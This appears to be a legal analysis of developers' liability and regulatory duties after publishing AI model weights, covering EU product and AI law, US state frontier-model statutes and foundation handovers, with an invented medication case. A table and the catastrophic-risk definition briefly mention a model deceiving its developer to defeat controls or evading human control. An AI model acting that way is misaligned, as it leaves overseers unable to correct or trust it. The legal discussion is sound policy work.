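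The figures measure how easily a buyer could find the information. More may have appeared in the manuals, warranties or terms of use linked from the product pages, which staff did not open, but few buyers would search longer than staff did. FTC staff concluded that not disclosing how long support will last might break existing law. A company may deceive customers if it suggests that a product will last but doesn't disclose when the necessary updates will end. If the product costs more than $15 and has a written warranty, not disclosing this may also violate a federal warranty law.

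The warranty law would rarely help someone who downloads a free model under an "as is" licence. The rule against deception could still apply if a company advertised its model as a dependable long-term base for health apps while planning to stop supporting it within months. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act addresses the problem more directly by requiring manufacturers to state when support will end.

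### The incentive to give up control early

A test based on control can favour the company that offers its users less protection. Suppose two companies release the same health model in 2028. The first supplies it in an app that updates itself. The second publishes the weights and says it will never release another version. In 2031, doctors discover that a common dose of a drug is dangerous. The first company may be liable if it fails to update its app. On the narrow reading of control, the second can argue that its model was safe by 2028 standards and that it has had no control since.

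Wagner's reasoning counts against rewarding the second company. Wagner wants liability to fall on whoever decides how safe a product will be, so that the decision reflects the full cost of accidents. Releasing a model with no way to correct it is a decision about how safe the product will be.

The usual reply is that giving up control does not excuse a defect that was already there at release. It is stronger for a model than for most products, because weights do not wear out. An unmodified copy contains the same numbers in 2035 as it did in 2028. If it recommends a drug dose that was already dangerous in 2028, the fault was almost certainly there from the start. The developer would have to prove that the fault was probably absent at release, and its lack of control since then is no defence.

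That leaves two situations in which giving up control early might help a developer. Facts about the world may change, as in the drug example, and make a once-correct answer dangerous. Or researchers may discover a weakness that was present at release but that nobody could have found then. In the second situation, a developer whose control ended in 2028 can rely on the state of knowledge at that time. These benefits are largest for new kinds of model whose weaknesses experts do not yet understand.

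A court could treat the lack of an update route as a defect in itself, because it must consider a product's design and technical features. The Cyber Resilience Act also requires manufacturers to be able to fix vulnerabilities through security updates. A company that deliberately made such updates impossible might break that rule from the start, and a person harmed by an attack on the product could then rely on the presumption of defectiveness. Someone harmed by outdated medical advice could not use the presumption in the same way, because the requirement concerns security.

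The broad reading of control would remove most of the incentive, since a developer that published the weights would keep control for as long as it could still publish a correction. But this reading would also create a smaller incentive for a company to dismiss the team that understands the model, or delete the training records, so that it can truthfully say it cannot supply an update. The company may also worry that issuing a correction will look like an admission that the old version was defective. Article 7(3) offers some reassurance, because it bars courts from finding the old version defective solely because a better one exists.

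### A timeline

Suppose the company in the invented case publishes its model's weights commercially on 1 February 2028, expects people to use the model for five years, and promises support until February 2033. Suppose also that the weights count as a product under both laws. According to *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026), Germany's new liability law covers apps, software and AI systems from 9 December 2026, so a German patient could rely on that law.

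| Date | Event | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 February 2028 | The company publishes the weights | The ten-year limit and the support period begin |
| 1 May 2028 | The modifier publishes the health version | A separate ten-year limit begins if the modification is substantial |
| 1 October 2028 | The company learns of the dangerous advice | On the broad reading of control, it risks liability if it could publish a needed correction and does not |
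| February 2033 | Support ends | The duty to correct new security flaws ends |
| 1 June 2034 | A wrong dose injures a patient | The patient may have a claim |
| 1 September 2034 | The patient learns what caused the injury and who may be liable | The three-year limit begins |
| 1 September 2037 | Three years have passed | The patient's time to sue runs out |
| 1 February 2038 | Ten years have passed | New claims over the original model end, except for slow-appearing injuries |
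| 1 February 2053 | Twenty-five years have passed | Claims for slow-appearing injuries end |

If the original model always gave the wrong dose, the patient can claim against the company even though support ended sixteen months before the injury. If the dose became unsafe only in 2031, the result depends on whether the company still controlled the model. If the modifier introduced the error, the company has a defence if it proves that its own version did not have the defect. A patient injured in December 2037 would have the same arguments but less than two months to bring a claim.

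If the company had released the weights a few months earlier, on 1 December 2027, ten days before the Cyber Resilience Act fully applied, it would have owed no support period unless somebody substantially modified the model later. It would still have had to report any flaw that it knew attackers were exploiting.

The Directive's exclusion of information is another obstacle for the patient, whatever the date. The EU's Court of Justice has held that printing harmful health advice did not make a newspaper a defective product. Wagner would apply the same rule to an e-book with wrong medical advice, and even to an app that misidentifies edible mushrooms. The company would say that a wrong dose is also just information. The patient could answer that a newspaper prints words an author has chosen, while a model produces each answer by running software. The patient could also cite recital 32, which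 holds manufacturers responsible when they design products that can develop unexpected behaviour. The patient's argument is the better one when a system works out a dose for a particular patient, but it is weaker when the system merely repeats a page from a medical handbook.

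## What do AI laws require after weights are published?

Liability law helps people after an injury, and the Cyber Resilience Act covers only security flaws. The EU's AI Act and new statutes in California, New York and Illinois regulate AI models whether or not they have hurt anyone. These laws require little from the developers of most published models. The main requirements for developers of the largest models are to test them before release, then monitor for problems and report them.

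### What an open licence excuses in Europe

Article 53 of the AI Act gives providers of general-purpose models four main duties. They must keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to firms that build the model into their own systems, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. These duties began in August 2025. Article 2, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), extends them to providers outside the EU that place a model on its market. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that a model can be placed on the market free of charge, but only as part of a commercial activity.

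*Article 53*, in the European Commission's online text, exempts a developer from the first two duties if it publishes the model's weights, along with information on its architecture and use, under a free and open-source licence. The licence must let people access, use, modify and distribute the model, so a developer whose licence forbids certain uses may lose the exemption. An exempt developer must still have a copyright policy, provide the training summary and cooperate with the authorities.

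This division makes sense. Anyone can test a published model, so firms that build on it depend less on the developer's documents. But copyright owners still need the summary, because they cannot tell from the weights which books or websites the developer used.

The exemption ends if the model has systemic risk, which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Openness may help outsiders discover that such a model is dangerous, but it does not reduce the danger, and it makes mistakes harder to correct. The provider of a model with systemic risk owes all four duties and several more. Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists the additional duties: testing the model (including with deliberate attacks), reducing systemic risks, tracking and reporting serious incidents, and protecting the model against cyberattack.

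The company in the invented case trained its model with 6×10²⁴ operations, which is below the threshold. If its licence qualifies, it owes a copyright policy, a training summary and cooperation, none of which would protect a patient from a wrong dose. The modifier owes nothing under these rules because its fine-tune was far too small to make it a provider. If the company had used twice as much computing power, its model would have crossed the threshold and the company's duties would be very different.

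### Monitoring copies that other people run

The Act describes the extra duties only in general terms. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out one way to meet them. It is part of a voluntary code of practice that independent experts drafted. A provider that does not follow the code must show the Commission that its own methods are adequate. The experts who led the drafting assumed only about 5 to 15 companies would need this chapter, and warned that the 10²⁵ threshold might soon cover hundreds of models.

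Companies that sign the code commit to monitoring a model after they release it. Measure 3.5 lists eleven ways to do this, and nine of them need no control over anyone's copy of the model. For example, a developer can collect feedback, open an anonymous reporting channel, pay people who find faults, and search software repositories, known malware and public forums for signs of how people use the model. The other two are logging what users type, which works mainly for copies the developer hosts, and checking a model's hidden reasoning, which concerns models whose weights are not public.

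Signatories must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model, unless it is comparable to one already found safe. Publishing the weights is one accepted way to do so. But evaluators should also get the version with the fewest safety measures, so a developer that has kept that version private must arrange access separately.

The code is less clear about when monitoring may stop. Monitoring lasts until the "retirement of the model from being made available on the market". When a company retires a hosted model, people can no longer use it. A company that takes down its download page could argue that it has also retired the model, although thousands of copies are still running. The better reading is probably that a model remains available while other businesses still supply it, because signatories are meant to interpret their commitments in light of the code's purpose of assessing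 and reducing systemic risk.

The commitment to protect the weights from theft expressly ends when the developer publishes them. Other commitments demand more of a developer that plans to publish. Its safety measures must be robust enough, given how it will distribute the model, to withstand attacks such as hostile fine-tuning. When it decides whether the risk is acceptable, it must leave a margin for the possibility that people will disable those measures. Tse and colleagues likewise argue that tests should trigger precautions at a lower level of danger for an open-weight model than for a hosted one, because restricted access to a hosted model can reduce the risk somewhat.

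### Reporting serious incidents

Signatories must send a first report to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises these models, when they learn that their model was involved in a serious incident. They have two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. They must report even if they only have a reasonable suspicion that the model caused the harm, directly or indirectly.

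Nothing in these rules limits them to copies that the developer runs. The developer should look for incidents in police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases, and tell those who modify or use the model how to report problems. The developer will often lack the conversation that led to the harm. The code allows for this by requiring information only to the best of the developer's knowledge and letting the developer record what it does not yet know.

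If the company's model had crossed the threshold and a patient died after following the health version's advice, the company would have ten days to report the death after learning that its model was involved. An objection that the modifier's version is a different model would be weak if the original model contributed to the mistake, because the code covers indirect involvement and calls for reports from modifiers.

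If the company learned of the dangerous advice before anyone was hurt, the advice would count as a "near miss" under the code. The company would not have to file an incident report, but might have to update the risk assessment it gave the AI Office.

After the first report, the developer must send updates at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. Resolving an incident means taking corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to reduce the related systemic risks. A developer could add a new filter to a hosted model, but after publishing weights it might have to release a corrected version and a warning. The AI Office could reasonably doubt that the incident was resolved if popular apps still used the old version. The code states that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make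 companies somewhat less afraid to report.

### What a recall could mean

The European Commission's online text of *Article 93* allows the Commission to ask a provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a systemic risk that has caused serious and well-founded concern, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The AI Office may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a systemic-risk model offers suitable commitments, the Commission can make them binding instead of requesting measures.

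Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider intentionally or negligently fails to comply with such a request.

The Act defines withdrawal and recall only for AI systems, but the definitions are a sensible guide for models. A withdrawal is meant to stop further supply. A recall is meant to get the system back, take it out of service or disable it. A developer can withdraw weights from its own page but cannot recall downloaded copies in the ordinary sense.

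A recall is defined by its aim, and a developer can pursue that aim in several useful ways. It can stop hosting the model, ask other sites to remove it, and publish digital fingerprints of the files so that those sites can recognise renamed copies. It can write to the deployers and modifiers it knows, explain the danger and offer a safer version. If it did all this and copies survived, the Commission would struggle to show that the developer had failed intentionally or negligently. If the developer did not even ask the main hosting site to take the files down, its lack of control would be a poor excuse.

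Such a recall would work best for accidents, because a hospital that learns its model gives dangerous advice will probably replace it. Someone who downloaded a model to attack the hospital will keep it.

As worded, the power to request a recall is not limited to models with systemic risk, so it also covers the company's smaller model. But recital 164, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, describes these requests as a way to enforce a provider's obligations. The company has few obligations, and none concerns wrong doses, so recalling its weights would be hard to justify. Regulators would have a much easier case against the deployer's app.

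### What changed in 2026

The Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models when they first applied. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, enforcement starts in 2026 for new models and in 2027 for those released before 2 August 2025. The developer of an older model therefore has until August 2027 to comply, even if the model's weights are already on thousands of computers.

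The European Commission gained a faster procedure in July. Under its *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), it can order interim measures before opening formal proceedings, including stopping a developer from making a model available, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and initial evidence of an infringement. Speed matters more for open weights than for hosted models, because an order made the day before publication could keep the weights private, while one made a month later would only stop the developer from continuing to supply them.

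The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also from July, amended many parts of the AI Act but left Articles 53 and 93 unchanged. It added a ban on AI systems that produce sexual images of children, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) gives 2 December 2026 as the date the ban took effect.

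Providers break the ban if they supply a system for that purpose. They also break it if people can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images without significant technical changes, and the system lacks reasonable safeguards to prevent this and to correct reported misuse. Under Recital 12, what counts as a reasonable correction depends partly on how the provider released the system, such as through open-source release. The developer of an open image generator therefore need not change copies on other people's computers, but it should respond to reports, for instance by correcting the version it still offers.

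This is the AI Act's clearest example of a duty that changes, but does not end, when a developer loses control. However, it covers only systems, and weights published alone may not count as a system until somebody adds the software needed to use them. The developer also has a defence if misuse requires substantial retraining. That defence would be much weaker for a developer who relied on a detachable filter, because removing the filter from a downloaded copy is hardly a significant technical change.

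Another amended rule, Article 25(4), requires a firm that builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system to make a written agreement with the model's supplier about the information, technical access and other help the firm needs. The rule exempts suppliers of most open-source components, but not suppliers of general-purpose models. If the app in the medication case is a medical device that needs outside certification, the rule will apply from August 2028. The deployer could then hardly rely on an anonymous download, because it would have to contact the model's supplier. If that supplier is the company, the company would learn whom to warn when it discovers a fault.

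### State laws on frontier models

As of December 2026, only California's law is in force. Senate Bill 53, whose text is in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act starts on 1 January 2027. So does most of the Illinois law, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Congress has passed none of the federal bills on the subject.

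California's law applies to "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* estimates that a handful of models exceed that threshold now, and that about 30 will by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. It also notes that the three state laws apply to developers anywhere in the world if people in those states can use their models. The company in the invented case is again far below the threshold.

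Publishing weights plainly counts as deployment in California, because under the statute a developer deploys a model when it lets outsiders use, change or copy it, or build it into other software. The developer must therefore publish a report at release that includes the model's intended uses, any restrictions and a way to contact the company. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the core requirements in Illinois and New York as substantially the same, so courts there would probably treat publication in the same way.

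After release, the developer's main duty is to report "critical safety incidents". The statute covers incidents involving the developer's frontier models and does not require the developer to have been running the copy involved. But some of the four categories of incident fit published weights better than others.

| Critical safety incident in California | Does it cover a stranger's copy? |
|---|---|
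| Somebody accesses, changes or steals weights without permission, causing death or injury | Rarely, because an open licence gives permission |
| A catastrophic risk leads to harm | Yes |
| Loss of control of the model causes death or injury | Arguably, though the developer had already given up control |
| The model deceives its developer to defeat its controls, increasing catastrophic risk | Hardly ever, because the developer has no controls over that copy |

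The second category is narrow. A risk is catastrophic only if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of property damage. The model must also do at least one of three things: give expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evade the control of its developer or user, or carry out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. An attack on a hospital may therefore fall outside the definition if a criminal closely directs the downloaded model, although this is one of the most obvious ways to misuse open weights.

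According to a committee analysis from the California State Assembly, the legislature also limited some categories to incidents that cause actual harm. A developer that finds a popular copy of its model with the refusals removed does not have to report it for that reason alone. One patient's death from a wrong dose would not normally require a report either, although a single death is enough under the European code.

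In California, developers have 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) puts the usual deadline in Illinois and New York at 72 hours. In Illinois, the period starts when the developer knows enough to reasonably believe an incident has occurred, so the developer cannot wait to finish investigating before it reports. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* lists the report's contents as the date, the reason the event qualifies and a brief description. A developer can supply all of these without access to the copy of the model involved.

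California's law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it and review it every year. The framework must describe how they identify and respond to incidents. The law does not expressly require developers to search for incidents, but a company whose framework promises to monitor public misuse of its weights must do so. The law gives no agency the power to order a recall, so it does not trigger the narrow American duty to carry out government-ordered recalls.

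### The age-check exemption

California took a different approach to open-source software in its 2025 Digital Age Assurance Act (AB 1043). The act requires the provider of an operating system to ask for a user's age or date of birth when the user sets up an account, and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but volunteers who maintain a version of the free operating system Linux may have no user accounts. The act also seemed to hold people responsible for contributing code to somebody else's system.

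Lawmakers responded with AB 1856, which Slater credits to open-source developers who explained the problem to them. The revised text exempts openly licensed software and covers only complete consumer applications and operating systems, not their components. Colorado did something similar. The age rules still apply to companies with the accounts and systems to carry them out, which supports Slater's argument that duties should reflect what an actor knows and controls.

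The argument is convincing for duties that only a central operator could perform. A law that required developers to check the age of everyone running downloaded weights would in effect ban publishing them. Slater also cites Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue that safety depends on how people deploy a model as well as on the model itself. In the medication case, the deployer can add warnings, have a pharmacist check doses or switch the feature off.

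It is a poor guide to models that could help somebody build a weapon. If one version of Linux does not check ages, other companies can still check them elsewhere, but if an attacker downloads a dangerous model, the attacker is the deployer, and no responsible company is in a position to protect the victims. The most important duty in that case is to test the model before release, when the developer has both knowledge and control. Slater's principle supports a strict duty at that stage.

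The California exemption also follows the principle only roughly, because it depends on the licence. A large company with user accounts and a legal department could qualify by choosing the right terms. Slater does not argue that openness should exempt anyone from regulation. The European approach fits that view better, because the licence reduces the paperwork for ordinary models but makes no difference once a model has systemic risk.

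### Which duties continue

The table shows the main duties after release as of December 2026. "Partly" means the developer can do something useful but cannot reach every copy or see every use.

| Law | Continuing duty | In force? | Can a developer without control perform it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, all general-purpose models | Maintain a copyright policy and cooperate with the authorities | Yes | Yes |
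| AI Act, models without the open-source exemption | Keep the documentation up to date | Yes | Yes |
| AI Act, systemic risk (as the code sets out) | Monitor the model | Yes | Partly, through public sources and reports from users |
| AI Act, systemic risk (as the code sets out) | Report serious incidents and update the risk assessment | Yes | Yes, once it learns of them, though details may be missing |
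| AI Act, Article 93 | Restrict, withdraw or recall the model on request | Yes | Partly; it can stop its own supply and ask others to act |
| AI Act, ban on abusive sexual images | Correct reported misuse of a system | Yes, since 2 December 2026 | Partly; the law takes open release into account |
| AI Act, high-risk systems | Agree in writing to help firms that use the model | From December 2027, or August 2028 for products such as medical devices | Yes, for firms that make contact |
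| California | Report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | Yes | Yes, once it discovers them |
| California, large developers | Follow the published safety framework and review it yearly | Yes | Mostly, depending on what it promises |
| New York | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours | From January 2027 | Yes, once it learns of them |
| Illinois | Report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is imminent danger | From January 2027 | Yes, once it learns of them |

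## Does handing a project to a foundation hand over the responsibility?

AI statutes and product law both assign duties to a particular party, such as the provider, manufacturer or seller. When a company transfers a project to a foundation, the foundation often takes on these duties for future versions, but the company remains liable for the versions it has already released.

### What a transfer moves

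Once a company has fully handed over the name, the files and the right to decide on later versions, the foundation is responsible for its own decisions, such as publishing a new version without testing it. Like a licence, the handover contract cannot cancel injured people's claims over earlier versions. The foundation may promise to reimburse the company for those claims, but it can pay only as much as its assets cover.

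While the company is solvent, someone injured by an old version has little reason to pursue the foundation. If the company has closed, the injured person needs to know whether the foundation inherited its liability. Under § 12 of the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a body that acquires another's assets does not normally inherit liability for its defective products. It does so only if:

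- it agreed to assume the liability;
- the transfer was a fraudulent way to escape debts or liabilities;
- the two bodies merged; or
- the new body is a continuation of the old one.

Courts usually treat a new organization as a continuation of the old one only if the same people own and manage both and the old one disappears. A foundation has no shareholders, and the company normally carries on with its other business, so few handovers would qualify. The fraud exception applies more plausibly if a failing company gives away its only valuable model just as claims begin to arrive.

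A few states go further. In *Ray v. Alad Corp.* (1977), a man fell from a defective ladder after its maker had sold the business and dissolved. The buyer went on making the same ladders under the same name. The Supreme Court of California held the buyer strictly liable because the takeover had left the man with nobody else to sue, and because the buyer could spread the cost and benefited from the old company's reputation. A foundation that continues a well-known model also benefits from its reputation, but it has no sales to spread the cost over. The Restatement rejects the California rule.

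A foundation that inherits no liability may still have to warn people about old versions. Section 13 applies if the foundation undertakes to maintain or repair the old product, or forms a similar relationship with the product's purchasers that could benefit the foundation economically. It must then warn if a reasonable organization in its position would, which depends on the same four conditions as the original seller's duty. This rule fits a foundation that takes over bug reports for an old model fairly well, but not one that receives only the name. If the foundation also keeps offering the old weights for download, an injured person can argue more simply that the foundation is itself supplying a model it may know to be dangerous.

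### Three handovers

In September 2022 Meta transferred PyTorch, a toolkit for building and training models, to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that houses many open-source projects. The Linux Foundation holds the PyTorch name. Within it, a new PyTorch Foundation has a governing board of companies that pay for membership, initially AMD, Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud, Meta, Microsoft Azure and Nvidia. The board manages the money, but the engineers who maintain the code, many of whom then worked for Meta, continued to make the technical decisions.

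Anthropic followed a similar plan with the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting AI applications to outside data and tools. The Agentic AI Foundation (2025), a fund within the Linux Foundation, announced its formation on 9 December 2025, with contributions from Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block. The Stack reported that its eight platinum members would get board seats and a say in the budget and the choice of new projects. According to MCPowered's unofficial guide, *Agentic AI Foundation*, Anthropic is one of the eight, and the Linux Foundation now handles the trademark while the original maintainers still direct the technical work in practice. *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story* (Nalley, 2026) identifies its author, the board's chair, as a director at Amazon Web Services.

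OpenClaw is an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks such as answering email on the user's own computer. Its creator, Peter Steinberger, joined OpenAI in February 2026. Mijares Torres (2026), in *OpenAI hires OpenClaw AI agent developer Peter Steinberg*, quoted OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as promising that the project would "live in a foundation" with OpenAI's continued support. In July, OpenClaw announced the foundation, an American non-profit with its own staff. The University of Michigan is its largest donor, and OpenAI is another major one. Steinberger "keeps making the calls, especially the technical ones", and leads a team at OpenAI that works on shared improvements.

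| | PyTorch | MCP | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the name? | Linux Foundation | Linux Foundation, according to MCPowered | Not stated in the launch announcement |
| Who pays? | Member companies, including Meta | Member companies, including Anthropic | Donors, including the University of Michigan and OpenAI |
| Who decides? | The board on money, the maintainers on code | The board on money and new projects, the maintainers on the protocol | Steinberger, especially on technical matters |
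| Who handles security reports? | The maintainers, through GitHub | The maintainers, through GitHub | The project's own security contacts and maintainers |

In all three cases, the original developer or its employer still funds the project, sits on its board or employs people who work on it. However, all three projects are code rather than model weights, so any competent programmer can read and correct them without the original company's help. A foundation that receives weights without the training records can fine-tune the model, but it will struggle to find out why the model gives a wrong answer.

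### A former owner that still steers

Funding a foundation or sitting on its board does not in itself make a company liable for what the foundation does. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), a case about pollution from a subsidiary's chemical plant, the US Supreme Court ruled that a parent company is directly liable if it ran the plant itself, but not just because it owns and supervises the subsidiary. Courts presume that directors of both companies act for the subsidiary when they manage its business, but the presumption does not cover an employee of the parent who holds no post at the subsidiary.

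By analogy, an Anthropic employee who votes on the Agentic AI Foundation's budget is acting for the foundation. If a company instead told its own engineers what to put into a foundation's next release, an injured person could argue that the company had made the decision itself. OpenClaw is harder to classify because its main decision-maker works for a donor. OpenAI's commitment to keeping the project independent is evidence in OpenAI's favor, but a court would want to know who actually gave the instructions.

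Helping with safety can also create a duty. Under § 324A of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, someone who undertakes to provide a service they should recognise as necessary to protect others can be liable for physical harm if they do it carelessly. This applies only if the carelessness increased the risk, somebody relied on the service, or the helper had taken over a duty the foundation owed. If a company agrees to sort a foundation's security reports and ignores the serious ones, this rule may apply even though the foundation owns everything.

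A company that keeps the trademark and licenses it to the foundation also risks liability for defects in the product. American courts have held trademark owners liable for defective products sold under their name when the owners took a substantial part in designing, making or distributing them. Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company can count as a manufacturer just because its name or trademark is on the product.

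The Directive's test of control also covers a manufacturer that can supply updates through a third party. If a company lends the foundation its engineers and computers, a patient could argue that the company still has that ability and should be liable for a missing update. This risk gives companies another reason to withdraw the staff who understand the model best, although a foundation needs them most in the first months.

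### Who released Stable Diffusion?

When several organisations contribute to a release, a court may have to decide which of them made it. The High Court of England and Wales had to decide this for Stable Diffusion, an image generator released in August 2022. Getty Images, a picture agency, sued Stability AI partly because the model sometimes reproduced Getty's watermarks. CompVis, a research group in Munich, and the company Runway had led the work on the first versions. Stability had provided the computing power, taken part in the planning and announced the launch on its website.

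In *Getty Images (US) Inc & Ors v Stability AI Limited* (2025), Getty relied on emails in which Stability's chief executive wrote about "our" model, and on a chat message saying when "we" would release it. The judge, Joanna Smith, considered this the normal language of collaborators. She found it more significant that the code and weights were on CompVis's pages on GitHub and Hugging Face, and that the licence named two researchers "and contributors" as the copyright owners. Stability's website linked to those pages, but in her view the links only told people where to find the files. She ruled that Stability was not directly liable for the release on the CompVis pages.

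Stability accepted that it had made the same versions available through its own online services and that it was responsible for the later versions. It had published version 2.0 on its own pages, under a licence naming it as a copyright owner. Bristows' *The judgment in Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge also held Stability, not the user, responsible for the watermarks in the pictures, because Stability controlled the training data.

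The ruling helps funders less than it may seem to, because Getty had formally given up any argument that Stability was jointly liable with the researchers. The judge therefore decided only direct liability, and she explained that directing, commissioning or even procuring another person's act does not create direct liability for infringing copyright or trademarks. An American negligence claim would raise the different question of whether the company was careless in its own part in the release. Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd* lists an appeal as pending.

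The evidence also shows that two weeks before the launch, an engineer at Hugging Face suggested giving the research model a different name from Stability's commercial service. If somebody made horrible pictures with the unfiltered model, he wrote, it might be hard to explain that the filtered service was something else. A company has the same problem if it gives its open model to a foundation but keeps selling a hosted version under a similar name. If it wants people to regard the foundation as the releaser, it should move the files, the licence notice and the announcements to the foundation, as well as the trademark.

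### Open-source stewards in Europe

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) gives some foundations security duties of their own as open-source stewards. A steward is a legal person, other than the manufacturer, that provides sustained support for developing particular open-source products intended for commercial activities and ensures the viability of those products. One-off donors and groups without legal form do not qualify. *Understanding Open Source Stewards and the Cyber Resilience Act* (Rybczynska, 2025) explains that companies can also be stewards if they support a project without directly commercialising it. The OpenClaw Foundation would probably qualify, since Microsoft and Nvidia build on its software. A foundation that supplies the software commercially itself is a manufacturer and has a manufacturer's full duties.

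Article 24, which Prighter's *Obligations of open-source software stewards* reproduces, gives stewards three main duties. First, they must adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages secure development, effective handling of vulnerabilities and voluntary reporting by developers. Second, they must cooperate with the national authorities that supervise products on the market. Third, they must report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting, to the extent that they are involved in the product's development, and severe incidents that affect the systems they provide for that work. For example, a foundation that runs the server where programmers store the code would have to report a serious break-in there.

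Article 24, like most of the Act, starts to apply in December 2027. The European Commission describes the regime as "light-touch", and stewards are exempt from the Act's fines but still subject to supervision. According to Sorena's *FAQ item index*, an unofficial guide, the authority must require a steward that breaks the rules to take corrective action.

The Act does not require stewards to provide support for a set period or to correct every flaw themselves. Companies that put open-source components into commercial products must check those components and handle vulnerabilities in the finished product. Slater cites the regime as an example of fitting duties to an actor's real role. The regime suits a foundation that coordinates volunteers and cannot order them to write a fix. It also lets a company move a project from a body that must fix security flaws to one that only needs a policy for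 handling them, although the company keeps its duties for products it has already placed on the market.

It is unsettled whether model weights fall under this regime. According to Addleshaw Goddard's *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, the Commission's July 2026 guidance on the Act treats software as covered if the user obtains it and runs it on their own side, but not if they only access it remotely. Downloaded weights meet that condition, but the Act defines software as computer code, and a file of weights contains numbers that do nothing until a separate program runs them.

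The product must also be open-source software, which the Act defines much as recital 14 of the Product Liability Directive does, by shared source code and an open licence. A foundation that publishes a model's weights, its training code and the program that runs it, all under such a licence, has a good claim to be a steward of the whole package. If it publishes only the weights and the program, it is probably a steward of the program, but its status for the weights is doubtful. If the licence forbids certain uses, the steward regime probably does not apply. A non-profit that gives such a model away outside any commercial activity may then have no duties under the Act. This is odd, because the less open project would have fewer duties than the more open one.

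### Foundations without money

Critics of handovers can object that a foundation with little money leaves victims unpaid. Suppose a court awards a patient $6 million against a foundation that has $2 million and no insurance. The patient receives at most a third of the award, and the next patient receives nothing. The foundation's most valuable asset may be a trademark, which loses much of its value once the public associates it with injuries.

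Even a large parent organisation may not help an injured person get compensation. The PyTorch project is legally a "series" of LF Projects, LLC, a Delaware company that holds Linux Foundation projects. Delaware law allows such a company to keep the assets of each series separate. This protects the other projects from one project's mistakes, but it also means that people with a claim against one series cannot collect from another.

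The objection is much weaker for old versions, because the original company is still liable for them. It is strongest for versions the foundation releases later. In Europe, a non-profit foundation will usually owe nothing for those under the Product Liability Directive. Unless a company built the model into a paid product, someone injured by it may have only a negligence claim against a foundation with little money.

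Supporters of foundations reply that preventing injuries matters more than paying for them, and that a neutral body maintains software better. Competitors are more willing to send engineers to a project that none of them owns, and the project can survive if its founder loses interest. OpenClaw is some evidence for this. *OpenClaw Struggles to Grow Up After Overnight Success* (Osawa and Drew) described volunteers trying to keep up with the project's rapid growth. In February 2026, OpenClaw's *Security Policy* named one security lead, and the project had no budget to pay people who reported flaws. By July, the foundation had ten full-time staff, six of them engineers, and Tencent had assigned maintainers to security and stability. In September, *Red Hat sponsors the OpenClaw Foundation* (Watt, 2026) announced another sponsor.

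These figures show that more people are working on the project, but they don't show whether its software has become safer. The improvement may also be due more to the money than to the foundation's neutrality, since OpenAI could have hired the same engineers directly. OpenClaw is unusually popular, whereas a foundation that takes over a model its company no longer wants may attract no sponsors.

The company chooses the foundation while it still controls the model, and it can foresee that a foundation may be unable to manage the model's risks. If it gives a model with known dangers to a foundation with no staff to read safety reports, an injured person could argue that the handover itself was careless. That argument would be hard to make against a company that transferred its test results, paid for several years of maintenance and insurance, and kept an engineer available to answer questions.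 Some of that help could be used as evidence that the company still controls the model, but it is also the best evidence that the company took reasonable care.

### The medication case

In the foundation variant of the invented case, the company transfers the name and the download page to the foundation in the sixth month after release. Two months later, the company learns that the health version gives dangerous advice. The company has the training records and the foundation can reach users, so neither can deal with the danger well alone.

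After the handover, an American patient can still claim that the company was careless when it published the original model. If the company released the model commercially, it may also have a duty to warn. It can no longer post a notice on the download page, but it can write to the foundation and the deployers it knows. Sending the foundation one vague email would be risky, because in the Buick case General Motors could not blame the dealership's foreseeable carelessness. A company that knows its foundation is slow to act should not assume the warning will reach anyone.

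The foundation did not release the original version and probably does not inherit liability for it. But once it receives the company's message, it knows of the danger and controls the page. If it leaves the model up for three weeks without a notice and another deployer downloads it in that time, a patient injured by that deployer's app has a plausible negligence claim against the foundation. The patient would have to show that the original model has the same fault, or that a notice about the health version would have changed what the deployer did.

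In Europe, the company remains the manufacturer of the version it supplied commercially. If its engineers still prepare the foundation's updates, the company probably also keeps control of that version and may be liable for failing to supply a correction. Even if the foundation counts as a steward, it would not have to report a wrong dose that didn't involve an attack.

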